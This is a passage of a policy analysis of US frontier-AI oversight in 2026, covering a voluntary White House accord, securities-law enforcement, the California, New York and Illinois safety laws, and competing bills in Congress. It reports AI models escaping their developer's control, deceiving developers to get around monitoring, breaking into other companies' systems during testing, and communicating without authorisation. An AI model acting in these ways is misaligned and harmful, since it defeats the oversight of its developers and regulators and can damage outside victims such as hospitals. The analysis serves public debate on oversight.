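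Companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have the standards they will be audited against. Each company writes its own standards, so two developers could both receive a clean audit in 2027 even if one had set itself a much easier test. The companies' regular meetings might produce a common standard, which would make the audits far more informative, but the December announcement gave no deadline for one.

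There is also no penalty for missing a date. If a company has no auditor on 1 January, the administration can criticise it in public, exclude it from meetings or look for an unrelated power to use against it. These measures would matter to a company that wants government contracts, but they depend on whether the president wants to use them, and he has told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

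### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, after his meeting with the AI executives, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which is supposed to bring these arrangements together. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the group would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and infrastructure operators as well as AI companies.

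Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the force. His three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who heads the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency; and Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon. The force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day term. The term ends around 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the accord's last deadline.

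Its members divided the work early. Stan reported in October that Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run a working group on the accord, and that Michael is responsible for the system laboratories will use to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). Kupor is gathering the views of the energy, manufacturing, security and finance industries.

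The task force has also commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the report's subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". The last may be the most significant, because the June order deals with what people might do with a model and contains almost nothing on a model that acts outside its developer's control.

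The task force cannot fine a company or take it to court, though some of its leaders can use the powers of the agencies they work for. Neither the Commerce Department, which manages the model reviews, nor the Treasury, which co-leads the June order, holds any of the four leadership posts. A developer could therefore discuss a new model's hacking capabilities with one group of officials and its audit arrangements with another, and be expected to report incidents to a third.

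The administration is also divided over how much oversight it wants. According to Curi, two senior figures, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, have quietly pushed for a degree of oversight, such as the voluntary reviews. Sacks and Michael worry that regulation would slow the development of models or reduce competition. Michael's position matters most, because he is building the incident reporting system. He might build an effective one anyway, since early warning of hacks is useful to the Pentagon. But many of the choices that determine whether a reporting system works, such as how minor an incident companies must report, also determine how much it burdens them.

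Kupor made the administration's best argument against legislating now when he told Curi that the worst course would be to assume "a static set of knowledge" and build a regulatory scheme on it that then had unintended consequences. A law written around training compute in 2023, for example, might already need revising. This is a reason not to fix technical details in a statute, but it is a much weaker objection to a law that names a responsible agency and lets it revise the details, which is how the government regulates aircraft and medicines.

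Kupor also suggested that the force might recommend that several federal agencies share the regulation of AI, although he said it was too early to know. That would fit the administration's preference for existing regulators, but it could leave nobody in charge of the model itself.

### Whether securities law can do the enforcing

Officials answer the complaint that the accord has no penalties by pointing to securities law, which protects investors. Curi reports that Kupor and others believe outside audits and direct reports to boards have severe implications under that law, and that these rival traditional government oversight. Clayton knows this field well, having chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the law, from 2017 to 2020.

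Suppose an auditor tells a company's board committee that its controls would not stop a model from hacking outsiders, and the company then assures investors that the controls work. A few months later, a model breaks into a hospital network and the share price falls by a fifth. Investors and the SEC can sue over the misleading statement, and the audit report makes their case much easier because it shows what the directors knew and when.

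Corporate law adds some pressure, because shareholders can sue directors who consciously ignore clear warnings, although they rarely win. A written warning from an audit makes it harder for directors to say that nobody raised the problem, and most will want to show that they did something about it. A voluntary promise can also acquire some legal force once a company makes it in public. A company that announced its compliance with the accord and then hired no auditor could face a claim that it had deceived investors or customers.

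However, securities law mainly punishes misleading statements and does not require models to be safe. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus, the document a company prepares before it sells shares to the public, warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such a warning is honest and helps protect the company if investors later sue, but it does not reduce the risk. A developer could disclose that its controls were weak, release the model anyway and have a good defence against a claim that it misled anyone.

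Securities law also judges a fact's importance by whether a reasonable investor would consider it significant. The valuation envisaged for Anthropic's stock market listing was more than $2 trillion. One model's break-in at a small firm, or a few false visa applications, might not noticeably affect a company of that size. The break-in would matter to the people at the small firm, but securities law was written for shareholders and gives the firm no claim as a victim.

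Coverage is also uneven. Google's parent company, Meta and Nvidia are publicly traded, so they must report regularly to investors. In September OpenAI delayed its public share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", while reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Those investors have some protection because the ban on fraud also applies to private sales, but a private company does not have to publish the regular reports that might alert the public to a change. OpenAI's reason for the delay may be a good one, but the delay also postpones the reporting obligations that officials are relying on.

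Timing is the most serious weakness. An investor's lawsuit follows a loss and can take years, so a ruling that a developer's annual report was misleading would come too late to stop a model from helping someone attack a power grid. Preventing that would require an official who has seen the test results and can tell the developer to wait. The SEC has no laboratory for testing AI models, and the accord doesn't give it any auditor's reports. No agency is responsible for checking whether the six companies have kept their promises, apart from a working group in a task force whose term ends in February.

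Securities law could therefore be useful in making boards take the audits seriously. But boards cannot use it to determine what a safe result would be, and the SEC is unlikely to have the expertise to tell them.

Part of the industry now wants more than a voluntary system. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) says that for models at the true frontier "government testing should be required before release". Microsoft did not sign the accord, and it has commercial reasons to favour rules that a company of its size can easily afford to follow. Its proposal would still give government testers a legal right to see a model before release, which CAISI lacks and the June order expressly does not create.

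## California, New York and Illinois: states as the first regulators

Three states have passed laws requiring some of what the White House only requests. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Under each law, large developers must publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents to a state office, and the attorney general can sue those that don't. None of the laws lets a state test a model or block its release on safety grounds.

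Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing the stricter SB 1047. New York's legislature had already passed a broader bill, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it. She had objected that it lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, signed on 27 March 2026, brought the law close to California's. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

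### A shared template

The three laws use the same two tests to decide who is covered. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a company that trains one is a "frontier developer". It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also publish a safety plan, called a "frontier AI framework", that covers ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of using its models internally.

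*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve an AI model doing one of three things: giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. New York and Illinois copied this definition almost word for word.

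The main differences are in who receives reports, how quickly, and what else a developer owes:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety plan and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general |
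| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who sues | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |

In all three states, a developer must report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report goes to the appropriate authority, such as the police, so the state's AI office may not be the first to learn of the incident.

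The penalties are small relative to revenue. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the revenue threshold for a large developer, and a far smaller share for the leading laboratories. The penalty clauses also apply only to large developers. A start-up with a frontier model and $100 million in revenue must report a critical incident, but no state can fine it under these clauses for failing to do so.

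### What the state offices can do

California gave the job to its Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. The office reviews incident reports and can pass them to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. Large developers also send it regular summaries of the risks from using their own models internally.

Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement the law, say this approach trusts companies to design their own safety practices and empowers government bodies to verify what they report. SB 53 does trust companies in this way, but government verification is closer to an aspiration, given the lack of independent verification that Kwon and Casper found. Ziosi and colleagues say California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure that enough information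 about serious incidents reaches the government. The study's contributors and advisers include people who now work for the Office of Emergency Services, Anthropic and OpenAI, so they know the system well but have a stake in it.

New York created the strongest office. It sits within the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Large developers will pay for the office. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, it can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements, such as what developers must disclose after an incident. The office could therefore ask for more information without waiting for the legislature, which the agencies in California and Illinois cannot do as easily.

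A large developer also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. The statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contact people but not the model's safety, so the requirement is not a safety licence. The office can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file. Illinois has a similar requirement.

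The main innovation in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is an independent audit, which large developers must commission every year from 2028. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, and the developer must publish the report, with permitted redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The White House accord also calls for an outside auditor, but its auditors report only to the company's board.

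An Illinois auditor checks whether the company has followed the law's requirements on safety plans and disclosures, and assesses its internal controls. The auditor does not have to test the model or decide whether the plan is strict enough, so a company with an undemanding plan could pass, as it could under the accord. The audit could still catch a company that promised a safeguard and never built it.

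California's SB 53 already requires the anonymous reporting channel, monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors that the Illinois law requires for whistleblowers, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents them as going beyond California. Both laws limit these specific protections to staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, but other employees may have protection under general whistleblower law.

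### Filings, enforcement and the summer's break-ins

Only California could have brought an enforcement case by December 2026, because New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force. The public cannot easily tell how many incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblower reports California has received, because SB 53 exempts them from public records requests. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for reports from employees, but both will publish only anonymised and aggregated information. The law covers so few companies that these annual reports may have to be vague to avoid identifying anyone.

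The statute also helps to explain why a state official could say that the attack on Hugging Face fell below the reporting threshold. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (its trained parameters), and a person is injured or killed;
- a catastrophic risk actually causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and a person is injured or killed;
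- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A model that breaks into another company's database and injures nobody will usually fit none of these categories. The fourth category might cover some test incidents, but it excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. New York and Illinois use the same four categories, so their 72-hour deadline alone would not have produced a report about Hugging Face. A state that wanted reports of such break-ins would have to widen the definition, for example to include any unauthorised access to an outside computer system.

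### Frontier models below the line

The 10^26 threshold began to look badly out of date on 4 December 2026, when Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. As Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan has access to the real figures, which outsiders have had to estimate.

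Counting reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts at tasks, would not put these models back above the threshold. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure already includes this stage. The state laws count it too, along with fine-tuning. According to the passage quoted in the post, in many cases the models used "considerably less" than 10^26.

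Anthropic is probably still covered. Kaplan wrote "most", and a reply to backslashN by Vladimir Nesov suggests that the company's Mythos and Fable models may have used more. One model above the threshold makes its maker a frontier developer. California and New York apply the term to anyone who "has trained" such a model, so a company keeps that status even if its later models are smaller. Illinois's law covers a person who "trains" one, so a company that had stopped doing very large training runs could argue that it no longer qualified there, though a court might doubt that the legislature meant to depart from the other two laws.

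But most of the duties concern frontier models, so they do not extend to everything a covered company makes. The statutes lead to the following results for a model below the line when its developer has another model above it:

| Duty | Does it apply to the smaller model? |
|---|---|
| Safety plan | No. The company must still have one, but it need cover only models above the line |
| Report at release | No |
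| Summaries of internal-use risk | No |
| Incident reports | No. California and Illinois encourage voluntary reports |
| Ban on false statements about catastrophic risk | Probably not, though the company still may not lie about following its safety plan |
| Disclosure statement in New York and Illinois | No, but the company still owes one for a larger model it develops or operates there |
| Illinois audit | Only indirectly, because the audit checks duties that concern larger models |
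| Whistleblower protection | Yes in California; in Illinois, the protection for reporting dangers covers only larger models |

California's whistleblower rules are the exception because their definition of catastrophic risk covers risks from any foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model), regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

Suppose a large developer has one model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and another, better at hacking, trained with 6 × 10^25. The smaller model escapes the company's control and disrupts a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. California's SB 53 only encourages the developer to report this, though it would require a report to the state within 15 days if the larger model had done the same thing. An employee responsible for incident risks who reasonably believed that the model posed a catastrophic danger could still alert the attorney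 general and be legally protected from retaliation. Under this law, the state might not learn of the case any other way.

A company can voluntarily narrow the gap by writing a safety plan that covers all its models. The attorney general could then argue that breaking the plan was a violation even if the model was below the law's threshold. The company could reasonably reply that the law defines the plan in terms of catastrophic risks from frontier models.

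A more efficient competitor could avoid the laws completely, even if its models were the most capable in the world. If it never trained or began training a model using more than 10^26 operations, it would not be a frontier developer, and even California's whistleblower rules would not apply. California's legislature foresaw that models "behind the frontier" might become dangerous and require another law, but it evidently did not expect models at the frontier to need so little compute.

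By 1 January 2027, and every year afterwards, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers. Among other things, the department must consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify this. These criteria are sensible, but they favour definitions based on compute over those based on capability tests.

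Lawmakers could lower the threshold to 10^25 operations, the level used in the European Union. David Sacks objected to a proposed threshold at that level on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he argued it could burden smaller developers and help better-funded laboratories. He put leading models at around 10^27 operations, but Kaplan's disclosure four days later showed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used far fewer.

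The cost objection is also weaker against the state laws, which apply their safety plan requirement and fines only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A small developer covered by a lower compute threshold would only have to issue a brief report when it releases a model and report any critical incident. A lower threshold therefore seems like a reasonable fix, but more efficient training may make it obsolete too.

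OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed another measure that companies could use to limit their own progress: pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan values it as a research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. One is that it does not capture reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could have very different abilities. In a state law, a test of the developer's spending combined with capability tests for its models would probably last longer than either measure.

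### State law or one national rule

The federal government was trying to limit state AI laws before New York and Illinois had theirs. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous and to make states with such laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. The order called for a legislative proposal to override, or preempt, conflicting state laws. Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act days later, Jones Walker noted, and Illinois acted the following summer.

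An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so unless Congress overrides the law, the federal government has to persuade a court that it violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law. One ground named in the order is that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. That argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers raised almost all of those pigs in other states. Free speech may be a better ground for challenging laws that force companies to publish information. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech. Facts about safety tests are less politically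 charged, so that ruling may not apply to laws that require AI companies to disclose them.

There are arguments for one national rule apart from these cases. A developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so California's laws affect customers in Texas who have no vote there. Levi and colleagues describe an "emerging patchwork" of state laws, and safety staff would waste time if all fifty states defined an incident differently. Federal agencies also have classified information about hacking and weapons that a state emergency office lacks.

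So far, however, the three state laws on frontier safety are fairly consistent. Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that they have effectively created a national standard, because their thresholds and main duties match. A company could meet all three incident deadlines by reporting within 72 hours, or within 24 in an emergency. Compliance costs would be a stronger argument against state regulation if many states wrote conflicting laws. Expertise is a better argument for federal responsibility, but developers can currently decline to submit their models to the federal experts.

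Governors defend their laws as a response to federal inaction. In a signing statement quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom stressed the value of California's example "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". When Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said that Congress and the president ought to pass something similar but that many of them were "captive to special interests", according to the Daily Herald. Ziosi and colleagues make the less partisan argument that California's experience can supply evidence for a later federal law. That benefit would disappear if Congress preempted the state laws before they had produced much evidence.

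Much of the dispute is about what would replace the state laws. A federal statute with equivalent duties and a competent agency would be better than three state offices with little power to check what companies tell them. Preemption without such duties would make safety plans and incident reports voluntary. Several bills in Congress include preemption clauses but differ greatly in what they would put in place of state law.

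California and New York can let a developer meet their incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document, although New York would still require copies of the reports. The federal government could therefore spare companies much of the duplicate reporting by publishing a suitable standard, without a new act of Congress. Illinois would accept a federal substitute for its whole act, but only if the substitute required independent audits at least as strict as those in the Illinois act.

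## Bills in Congress: six answers to which agency should be in charge

Several bills in Congress would give a federal body legal power over frontier developers, but none had become law by early December 2026. The bills expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. The bills differ mainly on which agency should lead and whether it could stop a model.

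| Proposal | Who would lead | Main power over a model |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | CAISI | Licenses private auditors and receives their reports |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | A new Under Secretary of Commerce | The Commerce Secretary can suspend a model in an emergency |
| Representative Trahan's revisions (November) | An Office of AI Security in Commerce | Assigns evaluators and issues corrective orders |
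| Senator Warner's bill (September) | An AI Safety Board | Access 45 days before release |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | Compulsory evaluation |
| OpenAI's blueprint (June) | CAISI | Tests models before release and recommends fixes |
| Anthropic's draft (October) | A court, at the government's request | Can halt a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |

### The House texts: from CAISI to a new Under Secretary

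Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* on 4 June. They wanted comments before introducing a bill, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Obernolte's office, 2026). Four other members, two from each party, backed the draft.

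The draft would write CAISI into law and authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029. CAISI's current budget is $15 million, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* from Trahan's office. CAISI's director would license private "independent verification organisations", and every developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire one. These organisations would check whether a company had followed its safety plan, as Illinois's auditors will, and also whether the plan was good enough. Trahan's office argues that private evaluators can adapt faster than a federal regulator.

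State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and could sue alongside the federal government. Trahan's office says this means the federal government "isn't a single point of failure". This would be a useful protection if an administration decided not to enforce the law. In return, states would lose the power to regulate how companies develop models, but only for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the preemption proposal had already brought Trahan significant criticism.

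The draft has a serious flaw in how it treats information. It bars federal and state governments from using what a company provides to CAISI to regulate the activity concerned, but it also directs CAISI to refer problems from audits to the attorney general. A company facing a lawsuit could argue that the restriction made the evidence unusable. CAISI's new legal status and the developers' reporting duties would also expire after three years, perhaps just as the new evaluators were becoming competent.

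On 23 July the sponsors introduced the frontier safety part as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows it pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The *FRONTIER Act* does not mention CAISI and replaces it as administrator with an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint. It has no expiry date.

The bill divides developers into three groups, and each group also owes the duties of the one before:

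- A **frontier developer** has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical incidents within 72 hours.
- A **large** one has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It must publish and follow a safety plan, and pay for a yearly audit of whether it has done so.
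- A **very large** one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also hire a licensed evaluator to judge whether its safety measures are adequate.

The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for safety plans, which no state does. The fines are also much larger than the states', at up to $1 million a day for each violation. A company at the $5 billion revenue threshold takes in about $4.6 million a day on average, so a continuing violation could cost it more than a fifth of its revenue.

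The FRONTIER Act would also improve incident reporting. Under the state laws, a loss of control counts only if somebody is injured or killed, and the bill drops that condition. Under the bill, OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face within 72 hours of realising what had happened, if a model involved was above the compute threshold. But the bill does not define "loss of control", so a company could still argue that a badly configured test did not qualify.

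The compute threshold is the bill's largest weakness. The Under Secretary would review every two years whether to raise it, but could not lower it. The drafters evidently expected training runs to keep growing. Kaplan's disclosure about Anthropic's models suggests that officials may need to lower the threshold, which would take another act of Congress. Like the state laws, the bill would not cover a developer that never crossed the threshold, however much money it spent.

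### What the licensed evaluators would do

The evaluator of a very large developer would send its findings to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, at least every six months. The company could not delay or soften a report before the government saw it. The evaluator would also cover models the company used only internally, and would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems on request.

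After each report, the company would have 14 days to explain how it planned to fix any problems. The evaluator would then have seven days to say whether those plans were adequate. If the evaluator concluded that new information undermined an earlier finding, it would have to tell the government within a week. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident.

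Evaluators would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks, which is a difficult standard to apply. Suppose a model could speed up the search for new antibiotics but also had a small chance of helping someone start a pandemic. Two competent evaluators could make very different estimates of the benefit and the risk, and the company would choose which of them to hire. The Under Secretary's licensing rules could narrow the range of acceptable methods, but an official would have to approve those methods before anyone knew which worked.

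The bill gives evaluators a reason to be candid. The Under Secretary must revoke an evaluator's licence if models it has verified are found to be inadequately protected, unless the evaluator had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the company failed to make. The June draft lacked this exception, so an evaluator could have lost its licence even after giving a clear warning. An evaluator could not be sued over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. That protection may be necessary to persuade anyone to do the job, but it leaves losing the licence as the main penalty for careless work.

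The bill leaves the Under Secretary to write rules on when a company must take corrective action, so it would not automatically have to follow its evaluator's recommendations. Neither House text requires the government to test a model itself before release.

### Stopping a model in an emergency

The June draft included no emergency power to stop a model. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Evaluators would have to refer such a risk to the Secretary within 72 hours of identifying it, as Trahan's office explains in *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

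The process has two stages. The Secretary first issues a provisional order based on a preliminary view of the evidence. The company gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The company can request a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of that request. The provisional order lasts no more than 45 days.

A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with new findings. The Secretary must publish it, with any necessary redactions, and must notify Congress of either type of order within three days. The company can challenge a final order in federal court in Washington, but it must obey the order in the meantime unless the court suspends it. Violations carry fines of up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully breaks an order faces up to ten years in prison.

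The order would also cover modified versions of the model and, by default, later models trained substantially on its outputs. Without this rule, a developer could retrain the suspended model slightly and release it under a new name.

These procedures are much fairer to developers than the June export order against Fable 5. But the Secretary, a political appointee, could act against the Under Secretary's advice. Courts could hear constitutional objections to a provisional order but could not review it on ordinary grounds until there was a final order. A mistaken 45-day suspension would be very expensive for a company about to launch its main product.

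Section 8 also makes this process the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The government could no longer use export controls for that purpose, but it could still use them for other reasons, so an administration might avoid the new procedure by calling its concern an ordinary national security risk. The clause covers only models above the compute threshold. For smaller models, officials would have only the improvised powers they used in June.

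ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) describes the bill as an improvement on the draft but calls for further changes. On 19 November, Trahan proposed her own revisions, which would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed official. The government would assign evaluators to companies and could issue corrective orders.

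The corrective orders may matter most in practice. Many dangerous findings will not point to an imminent catastrophe, and the July bill gives officials few options between asking for a fix and shutting a model down. An order to repair a specific safeguard would be easier to justify and would cost the company less to follow. Assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing lenient ones. Senate confirmation would not prevent the president from firing the head of the office, but it would give that person a public hearing and some standing in disputes with the Commerce Secretary.

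### Warner's bills and the Energy Department option

Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, has taken a different approach that starts with government access to the model. He introduced the Secure AI Development Act in July and a second bill in September.

The July bill would require developers to register their frontier models and give the NSA access at least 21 days before release. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) lists fines of at least $100,000 for each day a noncompliant model remains on the market. That minimum is small for a leading laboratory, but the access requirement is substantial because the company would have to hand over the model's weights and the software needed to run it, so the NSA could test the model on its own computers.

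Warner's definition of a frontier model is also more durable than the one in the House. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains that the July bill covers a model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance on tasks that pose serious risks. A board based at NIST would develop and update the tests. An efficiently trained model could therefore fall under the bill even if it used far fewer than 10^26 operations. The phrase "could be modified" might cover a great many models, though, and developers would need clear guidance from the board to know whether theirs were included.

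According to King & Spalding, the bill does not make release wait for the NSA to finish its tests, so the agency could still be examining a model when the public receives it. Warner's office (2026) described the bill's result as a mandatory secure testing environment for the most advanced models before deployment, which could suggest that a model must pass before anyone can use it.

The July bill kept incident reporting voluntary but defined an incident broadly. The Senate text (2026) covers any event that "materially increases the risk" of an AI system endangering life, health, property or the environment. That definition would include near misses such as the unauthorised communication between OpenAI's models in May, though OpenAI would not have had to report it.

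Warner's September bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, would create an AI Safety Board and require access to models 45 days before release. It sets deadlines of 30 days or 72 hours for reports. More than doubling the access period would give testers a realistic chance to find a problem, tell the developer and check the fix. It would also delay a finished model by 45 days unless the developer shared it while still improving it, in which case the government might have to test a model that was still changing.

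Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would put the Energy Department in charge. PYMNTS's *Senators to Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Provide Federal Oversight of AI Risks* (2025) reported their plan for a federal evaluation programme in September 2025. The department runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, so it already has powerful computers and scientists cleared to handle secrets. It has less experience of regulating commercial software, and its expertise is more useful for assessing weapons risks than for dealing with a model that submits false visa applications.

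The text the two senators introduced in 2025 would bar developers from releasing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they took part in the programme and gave the department the material it requested, which could include the model's weights. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day. Developers would have to submit to evaluation but would not have to pass. Hawley called the bill "pretty modest", Raw Story reported in *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. Compulsory evaluation would still be a large change from the voluntary reviews under the June order.

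An outline of another proposal, the SAFE AI Act, includes an emergency power to stop a model. For that power to work, the finished act would have to specify who could issue an order, what evidence they would need, how long the order would last and where the company could appeal (see Section 8).

### What the developers propose

OpenAI published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, on 2 June 2026, the day Trump signed the order on voluntary reviews. The plan recommends making CAISI permanent and, once it has enough staff and computing power, requiring it to evaluate the most capable models before public release. Its testing proposal is stronger than the FRONTIER Act's, which relies on private evaluators.

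But CAISI could only recommend fixes, not "approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its legal deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

OpenAI is reasonably concerned that an underfunded agency could hold up every new model for months without finding anything wrong. A company should not have to wait indefinitely because Congress refused to fund enough testers. But the deadline would also encourage companies to oppose larger budgets for CAISI, since a slow evaluator could never hold up a release. Congress could reduce this problem by allowing one short extension when preliminary tests find something serious.

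The blueprint argues that democratic governments, rather than companies acting alone, must ultimately decide the rules. That principle is hard to reconcile with letting the developer decide whether to release a model after a bad test result. Publishing the result would put pressure on the company, and customers such as banks might refuse a model with an alarming report. But a company in a close race with its competitors might still release the model and accept the lost sales.

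The incident reports proposed in OpenAI's blueprint would cover only "deployed models". The attack on Hugging Face involved an unreleased model under test, so the blueprint, written before the attack became public, might not have required a report on the most capable system involved. Elsewhere, the blueprint proposes periodic outside assessments of powerful models that companies keep in-house. It gives special attention to recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

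On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The government could block a model under the bill only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered the proposal weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said that the bill's wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite that part.

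Anthropic's draft leaves a model available until a judge is persuaded to stop it, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary stop the model first and hold the hearing afterwards. A court would be a strong safeguard against an administration that wanted to punish a company for its politics, and Anthropic was recently subject to an abrupt order. Judges can also act within days when they see an emergency. But they would depend on the evidence the government had collected, and officials who suspected a danger might need time with the model to prove it.

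### A dangerous finding three weeks before release

Suppose a very large developer plans to release a model above the 10^26 threshold on 1 March 2027. On 8 February the company's testers discover that the model can take control of the computers that run a regional power grid, and that users can easily get around the safeguard meant to prevent this. The company thinks it can fix the problem after release.

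Under the June House draft, the failed safeguard would probably count as a critical safety incident. The company would have 15 days to report it, so CAISI might not learn of it until 23 February. CAISI could then order an extra audit, which would be hard to finish in six days. If the company's safety plan ruled out releasing such a model, the federal or a state attorney general could ask a court to enforce the plan. If the plan allowed the release, the draft would give officials no clear way to prevent it.

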